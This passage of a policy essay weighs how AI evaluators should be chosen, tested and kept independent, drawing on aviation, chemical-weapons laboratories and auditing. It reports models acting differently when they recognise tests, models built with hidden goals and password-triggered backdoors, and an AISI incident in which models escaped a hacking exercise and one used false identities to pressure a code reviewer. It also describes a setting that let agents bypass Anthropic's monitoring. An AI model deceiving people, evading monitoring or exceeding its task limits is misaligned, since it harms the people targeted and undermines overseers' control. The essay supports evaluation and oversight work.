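| Aircraft safety | 2.4 | All three, with some outside help |
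| Medical software | 2.3 | All three, with some outside help |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | All three, but outsiders collect much of the evidence |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | Two of the three |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Helps develop the rules |
| Ratings of financial securities | 1.5 | Helps develop the rules |
| Radio equipment | 1.4 | Helps develop the rules and judges the auditors |
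| Company accounts | 1.4 | Helps develop the rules |

Public bodies do more where the ratings are higher. The fit is remarkably close, but the measures behind it are crude. Public attention, for example, is a count of Google News results. Stein and colleagues also rate the potential harm to outsiders as high for medical software and low for online platforms, although their data give the two the same impact and likelihood. Rating both as low would bring medical software down to 2.0, level with the platforms, so the order would still hold. More seriously, as they acknowledge, they describe how these regimes divide the work but do not measure how well the regimes perform.

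To check an airliner, inspectors have to visit factories and test the aircraft in real conditions, and a crash can kill people who had no say in the design. There are also few manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore writes rules, gathers evidence and judges it. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 of its staff do this work.

Radio equipment, such as wireless routers, comes in enormous variety and seldom hurts anyone. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence using established tests, while the state checks that the auditors are competent. Stein and colleagues estimate that this requires about eight federal staff.

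The difference between aircraft and radio equipment comes from the possible harm and the difficulty of the tests, not from secrecy. Stein and colleagues rate information about radio equipment as no less sensitive than information about aircraft, since export controls apply to both. Private bodies can evidently handle sensitive material if the state vets them.

Public control does not guarantee a good audit either. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Hadfield and Clark blame grossly underfunded FAA oversight and heavy reliance on the manufacturer to certify its own complex systems. The FAA depended on information from Boeing even though it had the formal authority to make the final decision.

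### What the method implies for frontier AI

For AI, the right operator depends on the test. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved when the danger is critical, such as help with biological weapons, and the evaluator needs to see some or all of a model's inner workings. State-appointed experts could join them. Private auditors could check a developer's management and most of its security under public supervision. They could also run simpler tests in which they only send the model questions and read its answers. By this standard, a private firm could reasonably check companies' controls under the White House accord, but the accord provides no public supervisor.

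Public bodies would need far more people than a small testing team. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff of other regimes to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion for 2024. Matching the staffing level in aviation would take 600 to 900 people, and matching the level in medical devices would take 100 to 200. They also consulted eleven people, mostly from developers, regulators and non-profits, and estimated that if the risks prove high, one kind of expert attack on one model could soon occupy 10 to 100 people for a month. They call all these figures rough and admit that the number of audits need not rise with revenue.

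The analogy with older industries is weakest on the most important question, how dangerous AI is. Stein and colleagues' possible scores for advanced AI range from 1.7, not far above financial ratings, to 2.9, above nuclear plants. Someone who expects catastrophe and someone who expects ordinary product faults can therefore both apply the method correctly and choose opposite forms of operator.

Radio laboratories also have a clear definition of a pass, which AI evaluators often lack. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's settings. AI also changes faster than aircraft do. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's model releases, whereas an aircraft design can stay in service for decades.

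In aviation and medicine, public bodies learned from years of access to company information, wrote clearer guidelines and only then handed more of the auditing to private firms. In AI, developers and small private groups already hold much of the knowledge, so a government that wants to supervise them well will probably have to do some testing itself, if only to learn how.

### The case for a market of licensed verifiers

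Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that the government supervise the testing but leave most of it to others. They introduced the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in a later paper. Clark's employer would be a customer in this market, though the scheme would also bind it.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the required outcomes and license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. They argue that legislatures cannot turn broad aims into technical rules fast enough, and that industry standards bodies have the expertise but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one of the licensed regulators, but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost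 and efficiency but not on safety, because the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the required outcomes.

Their worked example is biological weapons. The government would set a date by which frontier developers must hire a licensed "red-teaming" firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license firms whose work gives high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its view as methods improved.

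The guaranteed customers should attract investors, and engineers could leave AI developers to found testing firms. Hadfield and Clark think a public agency would invent testing tools more slowly, even with the same engineers, because it has less freedom to take financial risks. This is a fair point, but an agency could buy or borrow tools invented by others.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Dean Ball developed a version of the idea called "private governance", which Fathom then took up. Fathom describes a voluntary system in which developers seek certification from independent verification organizations (IVOs) that are separate from both industry and government. Freedman argues that IVOs would only measure what models can do, leaving elected governments to decide how to respond. He expects a shared body of measurements to be hard for any one administration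 to distort.

### Where the market argument is weakest

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl doubts that measurement can stay out of politics, noting that people still fight over vaccines despite good evidence that they are safe. He also expects verifiers to meet the minimum standard and then compete on speed and price, because developers and their customers would not bear all the harm from a disaster. Rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis.

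How well licensing private regulators works depends largely on whether the government can measure the outcome it wants. With self-driving cars, it can count accidents and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. With biological weapons, there may be nothing to count until an attack happens. The expert group would then have to judge the tests themselves, which takes the same scarce skill that the market is supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own technical experts.

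They also accept that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a kind of AI. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of such markets, suggests there might be far fewer regulators than AI companies. The frontier is closer to the reverse, with a few dozen evaluators and a handful of developers, so a developer can easily find another evaluator.

Fathom has moved somewhat towards its critics' position. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one. Yet in July Fathom (2026) welcomed a federal bill that would license competing verifiers for catastrophic risks. The case for a market looks strongest for products like the referral-sorting model, where there could be many suppliers and a hospital can count the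 mistakes.

The case for public involvement is stronger for catastrophic risks, but a public body without powers would not help much. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) observe that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Britain and the US already had government testing institutes, but these had no right to look inside the companies. A legislature could give that right to an agency or to a licensed private verifier.

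### Mixed forms

A public authority can appoint private evaluators and keep the final judgment. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does roughly this, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. It can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, called a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. The authority then decides what to do about the findings. An AI regulator could copy this, preferably making every appointment itself.

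Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts under standing agreements, so that the state doesn't have to run a new tender for each model. Experts who handle dangerous material could get security clearances in advance. For the most sensitive tests, they propose a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff would know where to look for problems, but they should have no say in the verdict.

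People disagree about whether the authority should also run tests. Kalkar and colleagues' rule against combining approval with evaluation would forbid this for any approving body, governmental or not. But Stein and colleagues advise government institutes both to audit critical systems and to review other auditors' work. Freedman would similarly have CAISI run evaluations while private verifiers report to it. An advantage of both arrangements is that people who have run difficult tests are better at spotting bad ones.

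A government could keep most of that advantage by giving the two jobs to separate bodies. Its testing institute would handle the secret work and advise on applications from private evaluators, but another body would make the decisions. That body could be a non-profit if a law gives its decisions legal effect. Someone outside the institute, perhaps a panel of experts with security clearance, would also have to review the institute's own tests.

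The authority must also make the final judgment itself. An authority without the staff to question an evaluator's report will tend to approve whatever it receives, much as the FAA relied on Boeing. One way to check is to ask how often the authority has sent a report back, and which of its staff found the fault.

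## How can a candidate prove that it is competent?

An authority can learn a lot from an evaluator's past reports, but it will have to approve most AI evaluators before they have produced many. In the meantime, it depends on what candidates submit, usually credentials, staff CVs and an account of their methods. Credentials mostly cover how the organisation runs and CVs cover its staff, so the authority can't learn from either whether the tests work.

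### Good staff with a bad test

When evaluating the model that sorts referral letters, a competent organisation keeps proper records, protects patient data and knows which version it tested. A competent evaluator can design a test, run it correctly and recognise when the results don't support a conclusion. A valid method measures what the evaluator claims it measures.

Suppose the test uses 2,000 neatly typed letters, but the hospitals receive many scans of handwriting. Even a skilled tester in a well-run laboratory would produce a precise error rate for letters unlike many of those the hospitals receive. A sound method is also of little use once the only person who understood it has left, and an excellent tester's results can be wrong if the organisation mixes up its files.

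Certifying practitioners does not make their method valid. Dentists who matched bite marks for American courts could hold certificates from a professional board, but in 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president reviewed the research and found that examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite.

Kalkar and colleagues want similar reviews for AI. Universities or national measurement institutes would study what each method can show and under what conditions. Each candidate would justify its choice of methods, and the approving body would inspect the candidate's work. The evaluator would have to disclose where no reliable method exists.

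With frontier models, it would probably have to do so often. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a single model to several agents working together. Some models also recognise tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a competent evaluator can follow a standard method perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

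### What the standards examine

Accreditors assess candidates against standards from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. Four of them matter here.

| Standard | Who it covers | What an accreditor checks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Staff, equipment, validation of methods, treatment of uncertainty, reports | Whether the tested product is good enough to use |
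| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | How the certifier evaluates, decides and follows up | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditors' competence, impartiality, the cycle of audits | How well the client's products work |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Certifiers of AI management systems | The same, plus knowledge of AI | Whether any particular model is safe |

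ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest fit for a group like METR or Apollo Research, because it covers testing itself and requires laboratories to validate methods they have invented. But the accreditor needs assessors who can judge whether the validation is sound, and such people are scarce in AI.

The newest of the four, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), is more specific about people. Each auditor must have at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. For up to two years after the year of publication, a certifier choosing a team leader can accept three information-security audits in place of three AI audits, so a leader today may know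 much more about information security than about AI.

BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification, so it benefits if buyers insist on accredited certifiers. But buyers probably do need a way to tell providers apart, since hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and many of the services come from AI developers.

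However, a certificate of this kind does not show that a model is safe. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. The auditor might check that the developer of the referral model assesses risks before each update and that somebody deals with complaints. The developer could do both and still ship a model that misfiles one urgent letter in twenty, either because its policy allows that rate or because its own tests missed the problem. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. A product certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 can reuse the certificate to avoid repeating checks, but somebody still has to test the product.

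### How chemical laboratories keep their status

Chemical weapons inspectors need laboratories whose findings are credible even when they implicate a government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty banning such weapons, therefore requires good results in proficiency tests as well as accreditation. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, or an equivalent standard, for analysing chemical warfare agents. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, and have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its latest three.

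In a proficiency test, an organiser who knows the right answers sends the same problem to every participant. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*, describes the test from the perspective of the laboratory she heads in Turkey. The laboratory receives six samples, only some of which contain added chemicals, and has 15 days to analyse them and report. One or two of the chemicals are often missing from the reference databases.

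The table shows how many regular participants received each grade in the two tests that the OPCW ran in 2025 and early 2026.

| Grade | What the laboratory did | 57th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identified every added chemical, with sufficient data | 2 | 12 |
| B | Identified all but one | 2 | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 8 | 3 |
| D | Identified less than half | 3 | 2 |
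| F | Reported a chemical that was not there | 1 | 0 |
| F* | Reported late | 1 | 0 |

A candidate needs to support its answers with evidence as well as get them right. In the OPCW's 58th test, Hungary's laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them (OPCW, 2026). False alarms can lower the grade further. In the 57th test, Algeria's laboratory identified six of seven chemicals with good data but got an F because it also named one that was absent (OPCW, 2025). Algeria had asked for the OPCW's help in 2014, and the OPCW (2024) announced the laboratory's designation ten years later. The laboratory is missing from the March 2026 list of designated laboratories, which gives no reason.

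A laboratory's results also depend heavily on which test it takes. At least 11 of the 16 laboratories that submitted reports on time in the 57th test missed the same chemical. Anyone comparing two AI evaluators should therefore give them the same problems.

Each test by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) includes about seven chemicals, and a designated laboratory can miss roughly one in 21 without failing. A laboratory that identified each chemical correctly 90% of the time would stay within that limit only about 36% of the time, if its errors were independent. After a failure, the OPCW may suspend or withdraw the laboratory's designation, and either way it stops sending the laboratory real samples. A laboratory that makes an error must also explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it may enter another test. In March 2026, the OPCW had 29 designated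 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them under suspension.

The OPCW assesses laboratories on real work as well as tests. Under its *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that does good work on real samples can earn an A in the next test. The OPCW judges that work by including control samples whose contents it already knows.

### Models with planted flaws

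For AI, an examiner could replace the spiked samples with models in which it has planted flaws. It might train one copy of the referral model to file a letter as routine whenever the patient's postcode begins with certain letters. It might train another to write malware only when the user gives a password. Some copies should have no planted flaw, because otherwise a candidate could do well by reporting a flaw every time.

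The candidate would get the same time and access as on a real job. As with the chemicals, it would earn full credit only if its evidence showed where the flaw was and how to reproduce it. The examiner would need new flaws for each round, because candidates remember old ones and talk to each other.

Anthropic has tried something like this on a small scale. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not. A score therefore partly reflects the candidate's access to the model, and an examiner that allows full access may overrate a candidate whose clients will allow much less.

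Kalkar and colleagues want individual testers to be certified. The certifiers would run proficiency tests under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisers of such tests. Where possible, they would add simulated cases to evaluators' ordinary work without telling them. This would show how evaluators perform in routine work as well as in an examination, though someone at the candidate's client would have to know about the simulation.

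A flaw that an examiner trains into a model in an afternoon may be cruder, and easier to find, than one that emerges over months of ordinary training. Planted chemicals don't have this problem. Thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas that the OPCW has used in its tests, is the same substance whoever makes it. An examiner also can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

### What 18 out of 20 establishes

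Suppose a candidate examines 20 flawed models and finds the flaw in 18. Its observed success rate is 90%, but with so few models, luck matters a lot. The standard exact calculation gives a 95% interval of about 68% to 99% for its true rate. A candidate with a true rate of 68% would find 18 or more of the flaws only about one time in 40, and one with a true rate just under 99% would find 18 or fewer about as rarely.

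The result is good evidence that the candidate finds more than half of such flaws, but weak evidence that it finds nine in ten. To get the lower end of the interval above 80%, the authority would need about 70 models at the same success rate. One thorough evaluation can take weeks, so the authority would have to build up that number over several rounds.

The score also does not clearly show that this candidate is better than a rival that found 15, whose interval is about 51% to 91%. Suppose both examined the same models, and the first found everything the rival found plus three more. When two equally good candidates differ on three models, all three differences will favour the same candidate a quarter of the time by chance.

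The calculation assumes that the 20 flaws are a fair sample of those that matter, and that finding one flaw does not make it easier to find another. If ten of them are versions of one trick, the candidate has shown much less competence than the interval suggests. The authority should also check which two flaws the candidate missed, since missing two trivial faults would be far less worrying than missing the only two cases of hidden hacking ability.

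The score doesn't measure false alarms, either. Even if the candidate also examined ten sound models and raised no alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 31%. The candidate would also fail the OPCW's standard of roughly one miss in 21. An authority that was equally strict with AI evaluators might have nobody to appoint, so it could reasonably start with a lower standard and publish a date for raising it.

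### Approval for defined work

A score applies only to the kind of flaw the candidate looked for. The OPCW grants separate designations for environmental and biomedical samples, each with its own tests, as OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains. Testing blood and urine requires more sensitive instruments than testing soil, and different skills. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly approve AI evaluators for defined categories of work, so that a group approved to assess classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to assess hacking ability. For a job that needs both, several evaluators could form a consortium, with one accountable for the result.

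The categories should be narrow enough that approval in one shows a specific competence. "Frontier safety" is too broad, because it would cover biology, hacking and deception, which need different experts to evaluate. But the categories shouldn't be so narrow that every new kind of agent needs a new approval, because approvals would soon lag behind new models.

Approved evaluators will still face questions they cannot answer, which is the argument for allowing "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Without that option, an evaluator that lacks the training records must guess or stay silent, and a developer can avoid a bad result by withholding those records. ISO/IEC already has a similar rule for certifiers of AI management systems. If a client withholds confidential material needed for an adequate audit, the certifier must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead.

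If hospitals treat a finding of "insufficient evidence" as a pass, the developer still gains by withholding the records. A timid evaluator could also use the finding to avoid annoying a client, so the evaluator should have to name the missing evidence and who holds it. An examiner can test whether candidates use the finding properly by including a few cases that nobody could settle with the material supplied, and giving credit to candidates that recognise them.

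### Testing without causing harm

An AI evaluator must keep the models it tests from acting outside the test, much as a chemical laboratory must keep its samples from leaking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure the code's reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

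AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full ability. It had accepted that risk with weaker models and conceded that it did not reconsider quickly enough. In some runs, errors in the set-up had also made the task appear to the models to be unsolvable within its intended scope. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

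AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. Until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as people intend, needed such instructions. AISI also could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. It concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack and drew broader lessons.

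Soon after the incident, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic's call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic also disclosed that, in some of its tests, a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, although the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access. The company hired METR to investigate those cases and planned its own assessment of the transcripts from AISI's test.

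AISI and Anthropic both have very capable staff, so skill at finding dangerous behaviour evidently does not guarantee skill at containing it. Safe conduct should be a separate condition of approval. Based on AISI's own changes, the authority could require a stated reason for any internet access, live monitoring that can block an action, and a check that the model can complete the task by permitted means. The authority could also stage a harmless breach during a trial evaluation and time how long the candidate takes to notice.

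A past incident does not necessarily disqualify a candidate. AISI detected its own incident, contacted the people affected, published the causes and planned a review by METR. A candidate that reports no incidents may have run safer tests, or it may not have been monitoring them.

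## How independent of AI developers must the operator be?

AISI and Anthropic both turned to METR after their testing incidents, and METR had worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI that year. The few groups that can do this work usually know the developers well. An evaluator with no connection to a developer would have no access to its systems, so a selector has to decide which ties to accept and on what terms.

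There are broadly three remedies for a conflict of interest. The evaluator can disclose it and let readers judge. The person concerned can recuse herself from the work it affects. Or a rule can ban the tie that creates the conflict.

Disclosure is the easiest of these and probably the weakest. Mother Jones, for example, disclosed in its critical article on OpenAI's assessors that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Readers can allow for that, but it's hard to know how much. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. Professional evaluators may behave better because they have reputations to protect.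 Even so, disclosure works best when readers can also check the evidence.

### Shares, consulting and jobs

Suppose a tester owns $3 million of shares in the developer she is auditing. A bad report that lowers the share price by 10% would cost her $300,000. Even without lying, she might repeat a test after a worrying result but stop after a reassuring one. A colleague with $200,000 in an index fund that has 1% of its money in the developer would lose only $200 from the same drop. A ban makes sense for large direct holdings like the tester's, but disclosure is enough for small indirect ones like her colleague's.

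Recusal works badly when a tester owns shares in a developer that used to employ her. If she stays out of audits of that developer, she will probably audit its competitors, and her shares give her a reason to be harsh on them. She may also be unable to sell the shares quickly, because many frontier developers are private companies.

Consulting for AI developers creates two problems. An evaluator that helped design a safeguard would be checking its own work, and one that sells other services may go easy on a client to keep the larger contract. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts what auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Putting consultants and auditors in separate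 teams helps with the first problem but less with the second, because the partners still share the profits. Evaluators should therefore be banned from advising on the systems they audit.

In AI, testing can be hard to distinguish from consulting. Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training and help to debug them, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may be very useful, but a selector should not count it as an audit. One workable rule is that an evaluator can report a fault and retest the repair, but cannot design the repair and then approve it.

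Later employment is harder to deal with, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer has nothing to disclose yet. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings relative to those of other agencies, but did not do so for other companies. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a temporary ban on taking such a job. This makes recruitment harder for a small non-profit, because its candidates may be able to earn far more at a developer and would have to give up that option for a year or two.

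### Access and the final text

An evaluator with no shares, no consulting and no wish to change jobs may still want to see the next model. If the developer can refuse, the evaluator has a reason to be agreeable. One of the employees whom OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. Recusal can't solve this, because every evaluator has the same problem, and a ban on depending on developers for access would end the work. (Dependence on the developer's money has a similar effect, but there a third party can collect and distribute the fees.)

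It helps if developers face consequences for refusing access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by AVERI, proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification. Similarly, financial auditors cannot give a clean opinion without sufficient evidence.

A developer that controls publication can bias what the public learns, even if the evaluator's judgement is sound. SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, says it follows the standard by letting developers see its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but not remove results because they are unfavourable. It says it discloses whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions and whether it was paid for the assessment, and that it never accepts payment that depends on the result.

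The most sensitive evidence is often the evidence of the fault. If a report says that monitoring failed but omits how, readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. Stating that the redactions were material at least lets readers know they are relying on the evaluator's word. But if a developer had the right to block whole reports, only favourable ones would be published, so a selector should treat that right as disqualifying.

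### How four sets of rules compare

AEF-1, published by Stosz and colleagues in 2025, was the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. ISO/IEC 42006 covers certifiers of AI management systems, and most of its rules on impartiality come from the more general ISO/IEC 17021-1. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act works together with detailed rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the table combines them.

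| Conflict | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues | Sarbanes-Oxley and SEC rules | ISO/IEC 42006 and 17021-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | Disclose | No direct shares for lead auditors; others disclose | No direct shares for the audit team or those who can influence it | Certifier must identify and manage the risk |
| Consulting for the client | Disclose | Strict boundary between audit and other work | Eight named services banned, and the oversight board can add more | No consulting on management systems |
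| Changing jobs | Disclose | Cooling-off in both directions, length not fixed | One year before someone from the audit team can take a top finance job at the client | Usually two years before a client's former consultant can audit it |
| Refusal of access | Say if access was insufficient | Adverse inference | No clean opinion without enough evidence | Audit cannot go ahead |
| Publication | Evaluator controls its own analysis and text | Company can correct facts and respond, but not influence conclusions | Company must file the auditor's report with its accounts | Client receives the report; the public can confirm the certificate |

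AEF-1 relies much more on disclosure than the accounting rules do. This is understandable because the standard is voluntary, and an evaluator that found it too strict could decline to adopt it. It was also written for outside evaluations of developers' systems, and Adan and colleagues found that it fitted some of their other cases imperfectly. Regulators enforce the accounting rules, and there are thousands of accountants to draw on. Under the one-year rule, for instance, an audit firm loses the client if a member of its team moves there too soon, so the firm has a reason to care about its staff's career plans.

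ISO/IEC 17021-1 is stricter than the others about advice. It lets auditors point out opportunities for improvement but forbids them to suggest the cause of a failure or its solution. This would be a poor rule for AI, because someone who has just found a way around a monitoring system usually knows why it worked, and keeping that from the developer would leave people at risk to protect a principle. A better safeguard would be to have someone else retest the repair.

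### Why lead auditors face a stricter rule

Brundage and colleagues start from the position that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but they relax this in a footnote. Only lead auditors would be barred from holding direct shares, while everyone else could keep theirs and disclose them. Many frontier AI experts own such shares, and excluding them all could leave too few people to do the audits. Similarly, if a long cooling-off period proved too restrictive, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit that somebody else leads.

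The stricter rule should apply to the lead auditor. The lead decides what to examine, which specialists to hire and what the report concludes, so any bias the lead has can affect the whole audit. A specialist's bias affects only one part, which a colleague can check.

But the lead might only be a front for a conflicted specialist who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any conflict rule, and they suggest having leads sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. This reply addresses dishonest leads better than honest ones who lack the expertise to check the specialist's work. If only one person on the team understands how the developer trains its models, the lead has to trust what she says about it.

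A specialist who owns shares in the developer is more credible when she reports a serious flaw, because doing so goes against her own interest, than when she reports finding nothing. The lead can therefore let people with ties to the developer search for faults, and have someone without ties repeat a sample of the tests that found none. This requires far fewer experts without ties than a complete ban would.

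The exception comes from a paper whose co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could be hired as auditors. They know well how small the pool of auditors is, but they would also benefit from a lenient rule.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can spend months among the people whose work she is judging, which makes conflicts of interest more acute, but she can also see things that nobody could find from outside. The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and made it bypass the monitoring entirely. It also found that a bug left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours.

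*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers allow continuous evaluation. Evaluators would examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models follow human intentions. They would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for any refusal. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They would take unresolved concerns to a senior safety employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body.

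Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assessments and requiring a cooling-off period before they can join the developer or a competitor, to keep them from growing too close to their hosts. An organisation with too few people to rotate could have staff who do not work at the developer review the findings periodically. This should catch weak reasoning, but reviewers who have never seen the systems may not notice what the embedded team failed to ask.

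Charnock and colleagues compare embedded AI evaluators with inspectors in nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two at every plant, and with the examiners who are continuously on site at the largest American banks. The comparison is good on access but weaker on independence. Those inspectors work for the state, and a plant's owner can't send them home, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is there with the developer's permission.

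Anthropic's plans are the most ambitious so far. According to Charnock and colleagues, the access Amodei promised is ongoing and comes with desks and company laptops. Anthropic could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or a security risk, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" will need a narrow definition, because almost any serious product fault is commercially sensitive.

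Accenture, the first evaluator under these plans, would easily pass some tests of independence. Brundage and colleagues mention that in other fields, a client counts as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be roughly 0.3% of it. A small non-profit that charged for one large assessment could easily exceed those limits.

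But this test measures only fees from the client. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt the product that its subsidiary, Faculty, evaluates. A report that put those companies off Claude could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation contract is worth. Disclosing this conflict does not remove it, and neither would recusing individual staff, because the conflict is the firm's. Either Accenture would have to separate Faculty's evaluation business from the rest of the firm and let it publish without Accenture's approval, or Anthropic would have to get another organisation to check the same claims.

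Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that embedded evaluation is an early sign of industry capture, where the evaluator comes to serve the company it should be checking. They also point to existing tensions over publishing the findings. They argue that as evaluation on the developer's terms becomes normal, it will mostly answer the developer's questions. A hospital group that wants to know whether a model misfiles referral letters would learn little from even a fully independent study of internal agents. This is a good reason not to rely on embedded evaluation alone, though the fault METR found in Anthropic's monitoring supports having some.

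OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 are narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi pointed out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* does include protocols on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

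### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees being willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, whose staff had spent six days on site that summer.

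Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that the company did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work, and said she had been unable to get the IT department to remove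 it.

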